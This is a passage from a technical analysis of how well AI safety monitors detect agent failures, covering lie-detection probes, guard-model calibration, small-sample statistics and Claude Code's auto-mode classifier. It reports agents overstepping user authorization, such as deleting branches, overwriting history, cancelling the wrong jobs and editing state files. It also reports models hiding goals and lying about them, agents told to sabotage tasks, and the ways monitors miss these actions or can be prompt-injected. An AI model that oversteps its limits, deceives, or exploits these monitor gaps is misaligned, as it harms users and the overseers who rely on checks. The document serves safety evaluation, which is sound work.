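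This is the strongest evidence that a detector can transfer to a new domain and format, but it has limits. The researchers set each threshold using the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in practice. On the second set of tasks, the general question caused too many false alarms in long runs, so they asked about "a hidden side task" instead, which already describes the kind of failure in the test. The agents had also been told to sabotage the task, and spontaneous sabotage might look different.

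The probes also needed far more than a handful of labels. Their performance kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 examples to the full set. But most of these labels were for false statements, which developers can produce easily and without causing harm. For a company that has no examples of sabotage, collecting thousands of these labels could be worthwhile.

The researchers then tried the probes on eight types of model with a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight and only 0.63 for the worst. This looks much better than the earlier probes' 0.75, though the researchers kept only lies that were clear from the model's reasoning. A much simpler method, measuring how strongly the model leaned toward admitting the lie, did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for one of the best probes.

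One of the eight models had the goal of promoting a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied doing so, but it behaved normally with customers on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. A test before release could therefore miss a hidden goal if nothing in the test activates it.

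The method also depends on the agent knowing it did something wrong. When Claude Code tried to delete the remote branches, it may have thought the user wanted this. If so, answering "No" to the researchers' question would be honest, and there would be no lie to detect.

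## How wrong are the probabilities when a new kind of failure appears?

The classifier trained on mass deletions put the risk of a data leak, a kind of failure it had not seen, at 1.8%, the same as for an ordinary action. A program that uses this estimate to decide whether to run the action, ask a person or stop the agent will treat the leak as routine. Developers can correct some errors in such probabilities with arithmetic or with labels from familiar cases, but neither method would have corrected this one.

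### Good ranking with bad probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector gives every failure a risk of 0.4% and every safe action a risk of 0.3%, its AUROC is 1, but anyone who trusts these probabilities will allow every failure. Conversely, if 1 in 10,000 actions is a failure, a detector that gives every action a risk of 0.01% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell failures from safe actions.

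The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts $N$ cases into bins by their stated probability, then compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of cases that turned out to be failures:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed}_m - \text{stated}_m\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$. Suppose a detector gives 900 actions a risk of 2%, and 18 of them fail. It gives another 100 actions a risk of 60%, and 30 of them fail. The stated risk matches the failure rate in the large bin and is 0.3 too high in the small one, so the ECE is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. Studies of language-model guards usually bin verdicts by confidence instead, and compare the confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are correct, so a stated risk of 1% counts as 99% confidence in "safe".

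Neural networks are often overconfident, and *temperature scaling* is a simple remedy. If $z$ is the logarithm of the odds that the detector assigns to failure, the adjusted probability is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

The developer picks the temperature $T$ that best fits a set of labeled cases held out from training. With $T=2$, a stated risk of 99% becomes 91%, and a stated risk of 1% becomes 9%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the cases or move any case across 50%, so it can make a wrong "safe" verdict less confident but can't reverse it.

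### Correcting for the base rate

A classifier trained on equal numbers of failures and safe cases overstates the danger in ordinary use, and no temperature fixes this. The correction multiplies the odds by the ratio between the odds of failure in use and in training:

$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}} = \frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

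where $\pi$ is the base rate. Suppose the classifier says 99%, which is odds of 99 to 1. Failures made up half of the training data, so the odds in training were 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds in use are 1/9,999. The product is 99/9,999, or about 0.0099, so the corrected probability is about 1%.

| Stated probability, equal classes | Corrected for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
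| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 0.98% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

Scores of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same, but they differ about tenfold after the correction, so high scores need to be very accurate. A developer with only fifty failures can't check whether a score of 99.9% is right, because it implies one safe case in a thousand and checking it would take thousands of high-scoring cases.

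The formula works because a classifier's odds combine how common failures are with how much better the case fits a typical failure than a typical safe case. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard, LLaDA-Guard, that calculates the second part directly. It hides words in a text and measures the log-likelihood of filling them in correctly, first when told that the text is unsafe and then when told that it is safe. The score is the first log-likelihood minus the second. If the two classes are equally common, this score is the log-odds that the text is unsafe. For any other base rate, a developer only has to add the log-odds of that base rate.

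This assumes that failures look the same in use as in training, and that safe cases do too. It allows failures to become rarer, but not to change in kind. If the deletion classifier was trained on equal numbers of failures and safe cases, the correction lowers the 1.8% probability it gave a leak to about 2 in a million. That would be right for an ordinary action with the same score, but the leak is an actual failure, so the correction makes its estimate even worse.

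### Ten new failures among 10,000 cases

Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on 10,000 cases. Then ten failures of a new kind arrive, and it gives each of them a risk of 1%. The stated probabilities for these ten add up to 0.1, but all ten fail, so the excess is 9.9 failures. Spread over 10,010 cases, this raises the ECE from zero to

$$\frac{9.9}{10{,}010} \approx 0.001$$

The detector has missed every new failure, and its calibration still looks excellent.

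New failures can even improve the ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose the detector slightly overestimated the risk before, giving all 10,000 cases a risk of 1% when only 90 of them failed. Its ECE was 0.001. Ten new failures bring the total to 100, almost exactly what the scores imply, and the ECE falls to about 0.00001.

The problem barely shows in averages over all cases because new failures are rare, but it is easier to see among cases confidently judged safe. Suppose 1,000 ordinary cases have a stated risk of 1%, so about ten should fail. If ten new failures are also given a 1% risk, the group has about twenty failures, and its true risk is about twice the stated one. Developers should compare the two risks as a ratio, since a difference of one percentage point sounds negligible.

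Researchers also have to report calibration separately for each type of failure. A test set of only leaks can't show whether a detector is calibrated, because any estimate below 100% would count as an error. A fair test mixes the leaks with safe cases in a realistic proportion and reports the risk the detector assigned to the leaks. Pham and colleagues distinguish tests with a new mechanism of harm from tests with a new layout or a new policy, and calibration results need the same breakdown.

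Some researchers count confident mistakes directly. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) defines the *silent failure rate* as the share of a classifier's errors that it makes with at least 80% confidence, and all ten new failures would count toward it. Lek and colleagues instead measure the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with over 90% confidence. The ten failures would raise that figure by only 0.1 percentage points, so it is nearly as insensitive to them as the ECE. Both measures also combine confident false alarms with confident misses, which a safety report should list separately.

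### How well calibrated language-model guards are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. These guards are now old, but the study shows how calibration can fail. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 for judging users' prompts and 0.114 for models' responses. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

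On prompts that contained jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.928 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.349. An F1 score of 0.928 means that at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Over 0.2 of the ECE must therefore come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. Liu and colleagues treat the result as a warning about WildGuard's reliability, but ECE counts underconfidence and overconfidence equally, and only overconfidence lets a harmful prompt pass unnoticed.

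Liu and colleagues also found that a temperature fitted on one kind of data helped little on another. They fitted it on XSTest, a public set of prompts, and applied it to every dataset. For the original Llama Guard, this cut the ECE on XSTest from 0.205 to 0.094, but on the harmful requests in HarmBench the ECE fell only from 0.681 to 0.667. An error that large probably means that the guard classified most of these requests as safe with high confidence, and a temperature can't change those classifications.

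*Contextual calibration* needs no labels. The developer gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, to see which verdict it favors, then rescales its probabilities to remove that bias. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for most guards, but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. On responses, it made several guards' calibration much worse.

Lek and colleagues published a newer comparison of 13 guards in September 2026, and the table shows five of them. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The last column is the *negative log-likelihood*, which penalizes confident mistakes most. The penalty for a harmful text is 9.2 if its stated risk was 0.01%, and 2.3 if its stated risk was 10%.

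| Guard | Ranking score | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on any dataset | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.032 to 0.269 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.021 to 0.238 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 0.906 | 0.126 | 0.035 to 0.305 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.034 to 0.271 | 1.69 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.019 to 0.160 | 0.33 |

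Of the five guards, Qwen3Guard has the best ranking but the worst average ECE. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood is more than three times as high, which suggests more extreme mistakes. Every guard's ECE is at least seven times as high on its worst dataset as on its best, so its average ECE is a poor guide to its ECE on a new dataset.

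Lek and colleagues kept the seven datasets in this comparison out of LLaDA-Guard's training. Some of the other guards' training data isn't public, so those guards may have been trained on some of the same texts. The datasets cover familiar harms such as violence and hate speech, so the results show how calibration changes between collections of text but not what happens with a new kind of harm. Harmful texts are also far more common in most of these datasets than in ordinary use, so even LLaDA-Guard's probabilities would need the base-rate correction.

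### When a guard is almost always certain

Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can produce very few intermediate scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter guard of this kind that judges text and images, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of safe cases, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its earlier level.

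Tied scores explain how recall can collapse like this. Suppose 5% of the safe cases get a score of one, along with most of the harmful ones. Flagging every case with that score causes five times as many false alarms as allowed, and no threshold can pick out the worst cases among those tied at one. Temperature scaling and the base-rate correction don't help, since both leave a probability of exactly one unchanged.

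Running the guard several times and averaging the verdicts probably wouldn't add much. When Na had it write new reasoning for the same input, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed.

Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing any reasoning. Scaling its scores with a single temperature reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.043 to 0.015 on standard benchmarks. This shows that a temperature fitted on familiar data can reduce calibration error on similar data.

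### A probability for an answer that isn't finished

A guard that watches an answer as the model writes it has to estimate the risk of text that doesn't exist yet. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, define this risk as the chance that the finished answer will be unsafe. They let the model complete the same beginning 16 times, have a judge model mark each completion as safe or unsafe, and use the unsafe share as the target:

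$$\tilde{C} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16} J(R_n)$$

where $J(R_n)$ is 1 if the judge marks completion $R_n$ as unsafe and 0 otherwise. ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the prompt and the probabilities that the model assigned to possible words at each step so far. In use, it needs no extra completions.

Huang, Yao and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods, using three language models and three collections of prompts. For Qwen3-8B on one collection, ProbGuard's ECE after ten tokens was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best existing monitor for unfinished answers. On average, its ECE was 72% lower than the best alternative's. But the test prompts came from the same three collections as the training prompts, and most of the other methods were trained to predict something else, such as whether the text so far is harmful.

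The target also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge doesn't recognize a new kind of harm, the target is zero for answers that contain it, and ProbGuard can match that target perfectly, so its measured ECE would be excellent. The judge also flagged 5.8% of safe responses in a test against human-made labels. If it does the same elsewhere, a beginning with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 gets an average target of about 6%. The probabilities can still be useful for comparing beginnings that often turn out badly, but they are of little use for estimating rare harm.

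ProbGuard also stopped nearly all attacks by six jailbreak methods. That is a detection result, and the paper doesn't report calibration on those attacks.

### Cars in conditions they never trained on

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, estimate the chance that a vehicle steered by camera will still be on its track, or in its lane, a given number of frames later. They fitted several standard corrections, including temperature scaling, on held-out data and kept the best. For one predictor in a simulated racing game, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.139 to 0.009 for predictions 180 frames ahead. On a small physical car, it lowered the ECE from 0.280 to 0.075 for predictions 90 frames ahead.

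These tests used new data from the same conditions. For images that differed strongly from the training data, the paper reports only detection results. The share of unsafe images that the racing game's evaluator classified as safe rose from 0.4% to 53%. Adjusting the evaluator to each new image reduced this to 7%, but the adjustment works by making predictions more consistent and more confident, so it may have made the probabilities less accurate.

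Few studies measure calibration on kinds of failure held out of training. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) is more typical. It finds its activation probes "reasonably well-calibrated" overall but reports only accuracy for each type of harm.

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, come closest. They drove the same type of small car in four conditions absent from training: darkness, blurred images, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. Their method raises the temperature when an image looks unfamiliar:

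$$T_{\text{eff}} = T\,e^{\,w_\rho\rho + w_\delta\delta}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how badly a world model reconstructs recent camera images, and $\delta$ measures unusual steering and uncertain predictions. The weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ were fitted on other kinds of artificial disturbance, such as fog and pixelation. The method also averages the predictions for nine slightly different versions of each image.

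| ECE | Darkness | Blur | Disturbed controls | Delays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Temperature based on distance from training data | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Their method | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

Temperature scaling fitted on normal driving removed only a fifth of the calibration error. The full method removed more than half, and its ECE in the new conditions was no worse than its 0.121 in normal conditions. Nearly all of the gain came from the averaging and the reconstruction error. The measure of unusual steering added no significant improvement, because a car with faulty controls soon drifts to places where its camera images also look unusual.

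There are two reasons not to expect the same success with a new kind of catastrophe. First, although the causes in this test were new, the failure was always leaving the track, and the predictor had many examples of that. Second, failures were common. Between 29% and 57% of the frames in each new condition were unsafe, so moving an uncertain estimate toward 50% made it more accurate. When failures are rare, the same adjustment produces false alarms. Tripling the temperature raises a predicted risk of 0.01% to more than 4%, even though nearly all the unfamiliar cases adjusted this way would be harmless.

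Better calibration also didn't restore the car's ability to predict danger. The base predictor's AUROC fell from 0.944 in normal conditions to 0.676 in darkness. A developer can improve such a predictor's calibration by making its probabilities less confident, but that doesn't identify which frames are dangerous.

### Ensembles, distance scores and abstention

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Averaging their probabilities makes the result less extreme when they disagree. Averaging would not help with the leak, because five logistic regressions trained on the same ordinary actions and mass deletions would all give no weight to how much data leaves the company and put the risk near 1.8%. Neural networks can disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, and Seo and colleagues' filter used this disagreement to catch some errors in its world model. But networks trained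 on the same data can also make the same mistake.

Mao, Wu and colleagues tested *Monte Carlo dropout* instead of a full ensemble. This substitute takes less compute: it runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. Its AUROC for distinguishing the new conditions from normal driving was 0.485, no better than guessing. The predictor's own confidence did little better, at 0.542, since it was about as high in the dark as in normal light.

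Distance scores worked better on that task, where reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.830. But an unfamiliar case isn't necessarily dangerous, and turning distance into a probability requires assumptions about how often new failures occur and how unusual they look. If a million actions include ten failures of a new kind, and a distance score flags nine of them along with 1% of the safe actions, only about 0.09% of the flagged actions are failures.

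A distance score is therefore more useful for deciding when to distrust the detector's probability than for replacing it. The detector can then *abstain*, giving no verdict and passing the case to a person or a slower check. In Na's tests, abstaining on the least confident half of the cases reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. It fell from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images, where the guard was less confident to begin with.

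Na's rule relies on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong, and the benchmarks contained familiar kinds of harm. The leak gets the same score as an ordinary action, so it would be among the last cases the classifier handed over. If the classifier also abstained on unfamiliar cases, it would catch the leak, provided the distance score accounts for how much data leaves the company.

Developers can also decline to promise an error rate when the data don't support one. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set a robot monitor's threshold only if the calibration data support limits on both false alarms and late or missed detections. On tasks the monitor had never seen, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of the runs with such a threshold, compared with 0% to 21%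 for other methods. The method certifies a threshold but doesn't turn the monitor's score into a probability.

Abstaining on unfamiliar actions leaves people to review them. In the example with a million actions, they would have to review about 10,000 to find nine failures. If actions run by default until someone has time to look, the leak still happens. If unfamiliar actions are blocked by default, about 10,000 harmless ones have to wait. That delay may be acceptable for a coding agent, but not for a car in traffic.

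## How can a detector be tested with only a few real failures?

Suppose a company tests its finished detector on 20 real failures kept out of training, and the detector catches all 20. The measured miss rate is zero, but the true one could be much higher. If the detector misses a share $m$ of all failures, it catches all $n$ of a random sample with probability $(1-m)^n$. For 20 failures, this probability is 5% when $m$ is about 14%. So the company can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 14%.

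In general, a test with no misses gives the limit

$$1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*.

| Failures tested, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

One miss among the 20 raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 14% to 22%. The same calculation applies to false alarms. The nuclear classifier raised none on a small number of harmless prompts, which was weak evidence that its false-alarm rate was low.

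*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gives a limit of this kind for AI models that check software changes. Twenty repeats showed only that the largest model's verdict changes between runs less than about 16% of the time. This is slightly above the 14% that a one-sided 95% limit would give, probably because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

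The formula also assumes that the test cases are independent. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode against attacks that plant instructions in web pages and other material the agent reads. The testers wrote 72 attack scenarios and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4%. But if repeating a scenario nearly always gives the same outcome, the effective sample size is closer to 72, and the limit is about 4%.

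This test also shows little about the detector, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded with auto mode off.

### Setting the threshold from the failures

A company can also use its failures to choose the alarm threshold. Robot monitors get a limit on false alarms by ranking the scores of successful runs, and the same argument works for misses. Take $n$ failures that played no part in training and put the threshold at the lowest of their scores. If the next failure is exchangeable with these, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The detector misses it only if it comes last, so the expected miss rate is at most

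$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Nineteen failures are enough for 5%, and 99 for 1%.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues developed this kind of guarantee for robots and driver warnings. They tested it on two collections of driving recordings, counting a situation as unsafe if another car came too close. Most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe situations. The miss rate stayed within the limit, and in many cases the system raised false alarms in less than 1% of safe situations.

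Like the limit on false alarms, the 5% is an average. For any one set of 19 failures, there is a 38% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. To be 95% confident that it is below 5%, the company needs 59 failures, the same number as in the formula for a test without misses. Luo and colleagues compare their method with a standard calculation that would require about 600 failures here. This comparison makes the saving look about ten times larger than it is, because 59 failures are enough when the threshold is at the lowest score.

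The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. If one of the 19 failures looks almost like a safe case, the threshold drops to its score, and the detector flags every safe case above it. Luo and colleagues also prove that too few failures make a strict target useless. With ten failures, setting the threshold at the lowest score guarantees only a miss rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%. A detector that uses only the ranking of scores can reach 1% by ignoring the ranking in 89% of cases and raising the alarm anyway, but it then flags at least 89% of safe cases.

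A novel failure type breaks the guarantee because it isn't exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose all 19 failures are mass deletions and the next one is a data leak. The deletion classifier described earlier puts a typical deletion's risk at 98% and a leak's at 2%, so the leak would almost always score lowest. The detector would still miss 5% of deletions on average, but it would miss nearly every leak. If a fifth of future failures were leaks, it would miss about 24% of all failures.

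### Nine misses among 52 dangerous actions

Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from 6% to 81%, so it is a useful example of what miss rates depend on. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a Claude model that follows written rules. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools.

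The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the number of cases.

| Test set | Cases | What the percentages measure | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
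|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 8–30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4–7% |

A miss rate of 17% is about 9 misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be half as high or nearly twice as high. (The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 misses, which is not a whole number, so it may be an average over several runs.) The synthetic set gives a much narrower interval, but that interval applies only to synthetic attempts to send data outside.

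Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can release actions the first stage flagged but can't catch any the first stage missed. Adding the second stage therefore lowered false alarms and raised misses. It released about 95% of the ordinary actions the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Reasoning probably gives the second stage more chances to find apparent consent. There is less apparent consent to find in attempts to send private data outside, which may be why the classifier missed fewer of them.

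The 8–30% interval accounts only for chance in which 52 actions ended up in the set. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward, so the set contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the first stage and compare other designs, so the measured miss rate is probably somewhat too low.

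### Why later tests found 11% and 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests that an agent could easily interpret too broadly. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance work. In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where another job, which the agent must leave alone, has almost the same name. For each request, fixed rules determined which jobs, files, branches or services the agent was allowed to affect, and any action that affected something else counted as unsafe.

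| Task | Unsafe actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 (93%) |
| Canceling jobs | 32 | 17 (53%) |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| All tasks | 142 | 115 (81%) |

The total depends heavily on one task. Without the stored files, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%.

The miss rate also depends on what counts as a miss. Of the 115 missed actions, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the file that recorded the system's state. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it, or 70%. That rate is more useful to someone trying to improve the classifier than the 81%, which includes the file edits and is relevant to a company whose project files control running systems.

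The classifier had little chance of getting some of these cases right because it has no access to the output of the agent's tools. If two jobs have similar names, it may lack the information to determine which one belongs to the user. It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it checked.

A Claude model applied the rules to each action, and a human checker agreed with its labels on 44 of 50. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But if the same share of all 253 labels is doubtful, about 30 are in question. Even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, auto mode would still have missed 85 of the remaining 112 unsafe actions, or 76%. This many labeling errors therefore can't explain the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%.

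Anthropic's August 2026 study replaced one permission prompt in each tester's session with a dangerous command and got a much better result. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed 116, or 11%, while the testers rejected 143. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

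These commands were probably easier for a classifier to catch. They were clearly dangerous, and since the vendor had swapped them in, the conversation was less likely to contain anything that looked like consent. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If there were only 20, each shown about 50 times, we would learn much less about other commands than we would from 1,053 different ones. For example, missing two of 20 independent commands gives an interval of 1% to 32% for the miss rate.

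The choice of cases could explain most of the difference between these results. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of blatant violations and 70% of those that depend on exactly what the user authorized. It would miss 18% of the violations in a test set where 20% are of the second kind, and 70% in a set containing only that kind. Anthropic also changed the classifier during this period, for example by giving it more information about the code repository, so the August result is for a slightly different system.

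None of these figures is the miss rate in everyday use. To estimate that, someone would have to search a random sample of sessions for dangerous actions, including ones nobody had noticed. When such actions are rare, this takes a very large number of labels.

### When nobody is sure which cases are failures

With so few failures, a handful of doubtful labels can change the result. If five of the nine actions that auto mode missed turned out to have the user's permission, the miss rate would be 4 in 47, or 9%. If five of the blocked actions had permission instead, it would be 9 in 47, or 19%.

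When a language model labels the cases, which ones count as failures can depend on the model chosen. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety company, had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of coding agents at work. Some models consistently gave higher ratings than others. If a test counts every case rated 7 or above as a failure, changing the rating model changes the set of failures.

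Labels for deception are even harder to check, because they depend on what a model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the clearly labeled examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception, meaning deliberate attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three problems:

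- **Reflexes:** a model that learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no aim of misleading Alice.
- **Role-play:** in one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, a model plays a Secret Service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as in a novel. MASK would label this dishonest, although the model may just have been writing fiction.
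- **Changed beliefs:** when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. It may have believed what it was told, in which case it wasn't lying.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find them useful but insufficient. One is to label a case as deceptive only if the model states its intention to deceive in its written reasoning, but this labels any unstated deception as honest. A detector that recognizes only written intentions would get a perfect score on such a test and still miss the models that hide their intentions best.

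Another way is to look for statements that the model knows are false, whatever its intentions. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with FIBS, their dataset of true and false statements. Most of its false statements contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so a reader can check the label from the conversation alone. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they checked the labels against the judgment of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate misses any mistakes that Claude Fable 5 shares with the original labels.

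An error rate of 0.74% does little harm in a dataset where half the cases are false statements. In a log with one failure in 10,000 actions, a detector with the same error rate would label about 74 safe actions as failures for every real failure.

Checking the label is circular when the lie is about a model's own hidden beliefs. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore include only lies that can be detected another way, such as from the model's reasoning. Lies that leave no such evidence might be harder to detect, and nobody can measure how much harder.

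Research on human liars has a similar weakness. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) combines the results of many studies and estimates that measured accuracy may be 5.7 percentage points too high when researchers can't verify who was lying. One possible reason is that when researchers tell people to lie or to be honest, the two groups differ more clearly than they do in real life.

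### Holding out whole kinds of failure

Randomly splitting the failures into training and test sets puts some of every known type in both. The result then shows how well the detector recognizes more failures of the same types. To estimate how it would do on a new type, developers can remove one type at a time from training:

1. They group the failures by how the harm comes about, before training anything. Rewritten versions of one incident stay in the same group as the original, along with any synthetic examples based on it.
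2. They train the detector without one group and choose its settings and threshold using only the remaining groups and safe cases.
3. They test it on the group they left out and on safe cases it hasn't seen, including harmless ones that resemble that kind of failure.
4. They repeat this for every group and report the number of misses and the number of separate incidents in each.
5. At least two people label the test cases independently. The developers report the results with and without the cases on which those people disagree.

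The threshold in the second step needs particular care. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for an earlier lie detector. After they corrected it, the detector caught 73% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, down from at least 96%.

The table shows invented results for a company with 40 failures. In both columns, the detector was tested on failures it had not trained on, but in the first column it had trained on other failures of the same type.

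| Type of failure | Missed, same type in training | Missed, type held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mass deletions | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Data leaks | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Use of someone else's password | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Skipped safety checks | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 3 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

If the company reported only the 7.5% miss rate from the first column, nobody would learn that the detector depends on having seen leaks before. The counts also show how uncertain each result is. Nine misses in ten gives an interval of 55% to nearly 100% for the miss rate, which is wide but clear enough to act on. Two misses in ten gives 3% to 56%, so the company can't tell whether the detector handles unfamiliar deletions well.

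An outside tester can keep some failures secret, which prevents the developers from tuning the detector on them. Anthropic arranged such a test for auto mode. The testers gave the company one set of synthetic attacks and kept another secret. After Anthropic used the first set to strengthen the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. It would also be evidence about new types of attack if the testers had kept whole types out of the set they shared.

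Even a perfect result on held-out types would leave a lot of uncertainty, because the sample size is then the number of types. Suppose the detector did well on all four types in the table when the company held them out. The formula for a test without misses, with $n=4$, gives an upper limit of 53% on the share of types it does badly on. So even if the four were a random sample of all the ways the agent can fail, the detector might do badly on half of the others. And they aren't a random sample, because they are the types somebody has already noticed.
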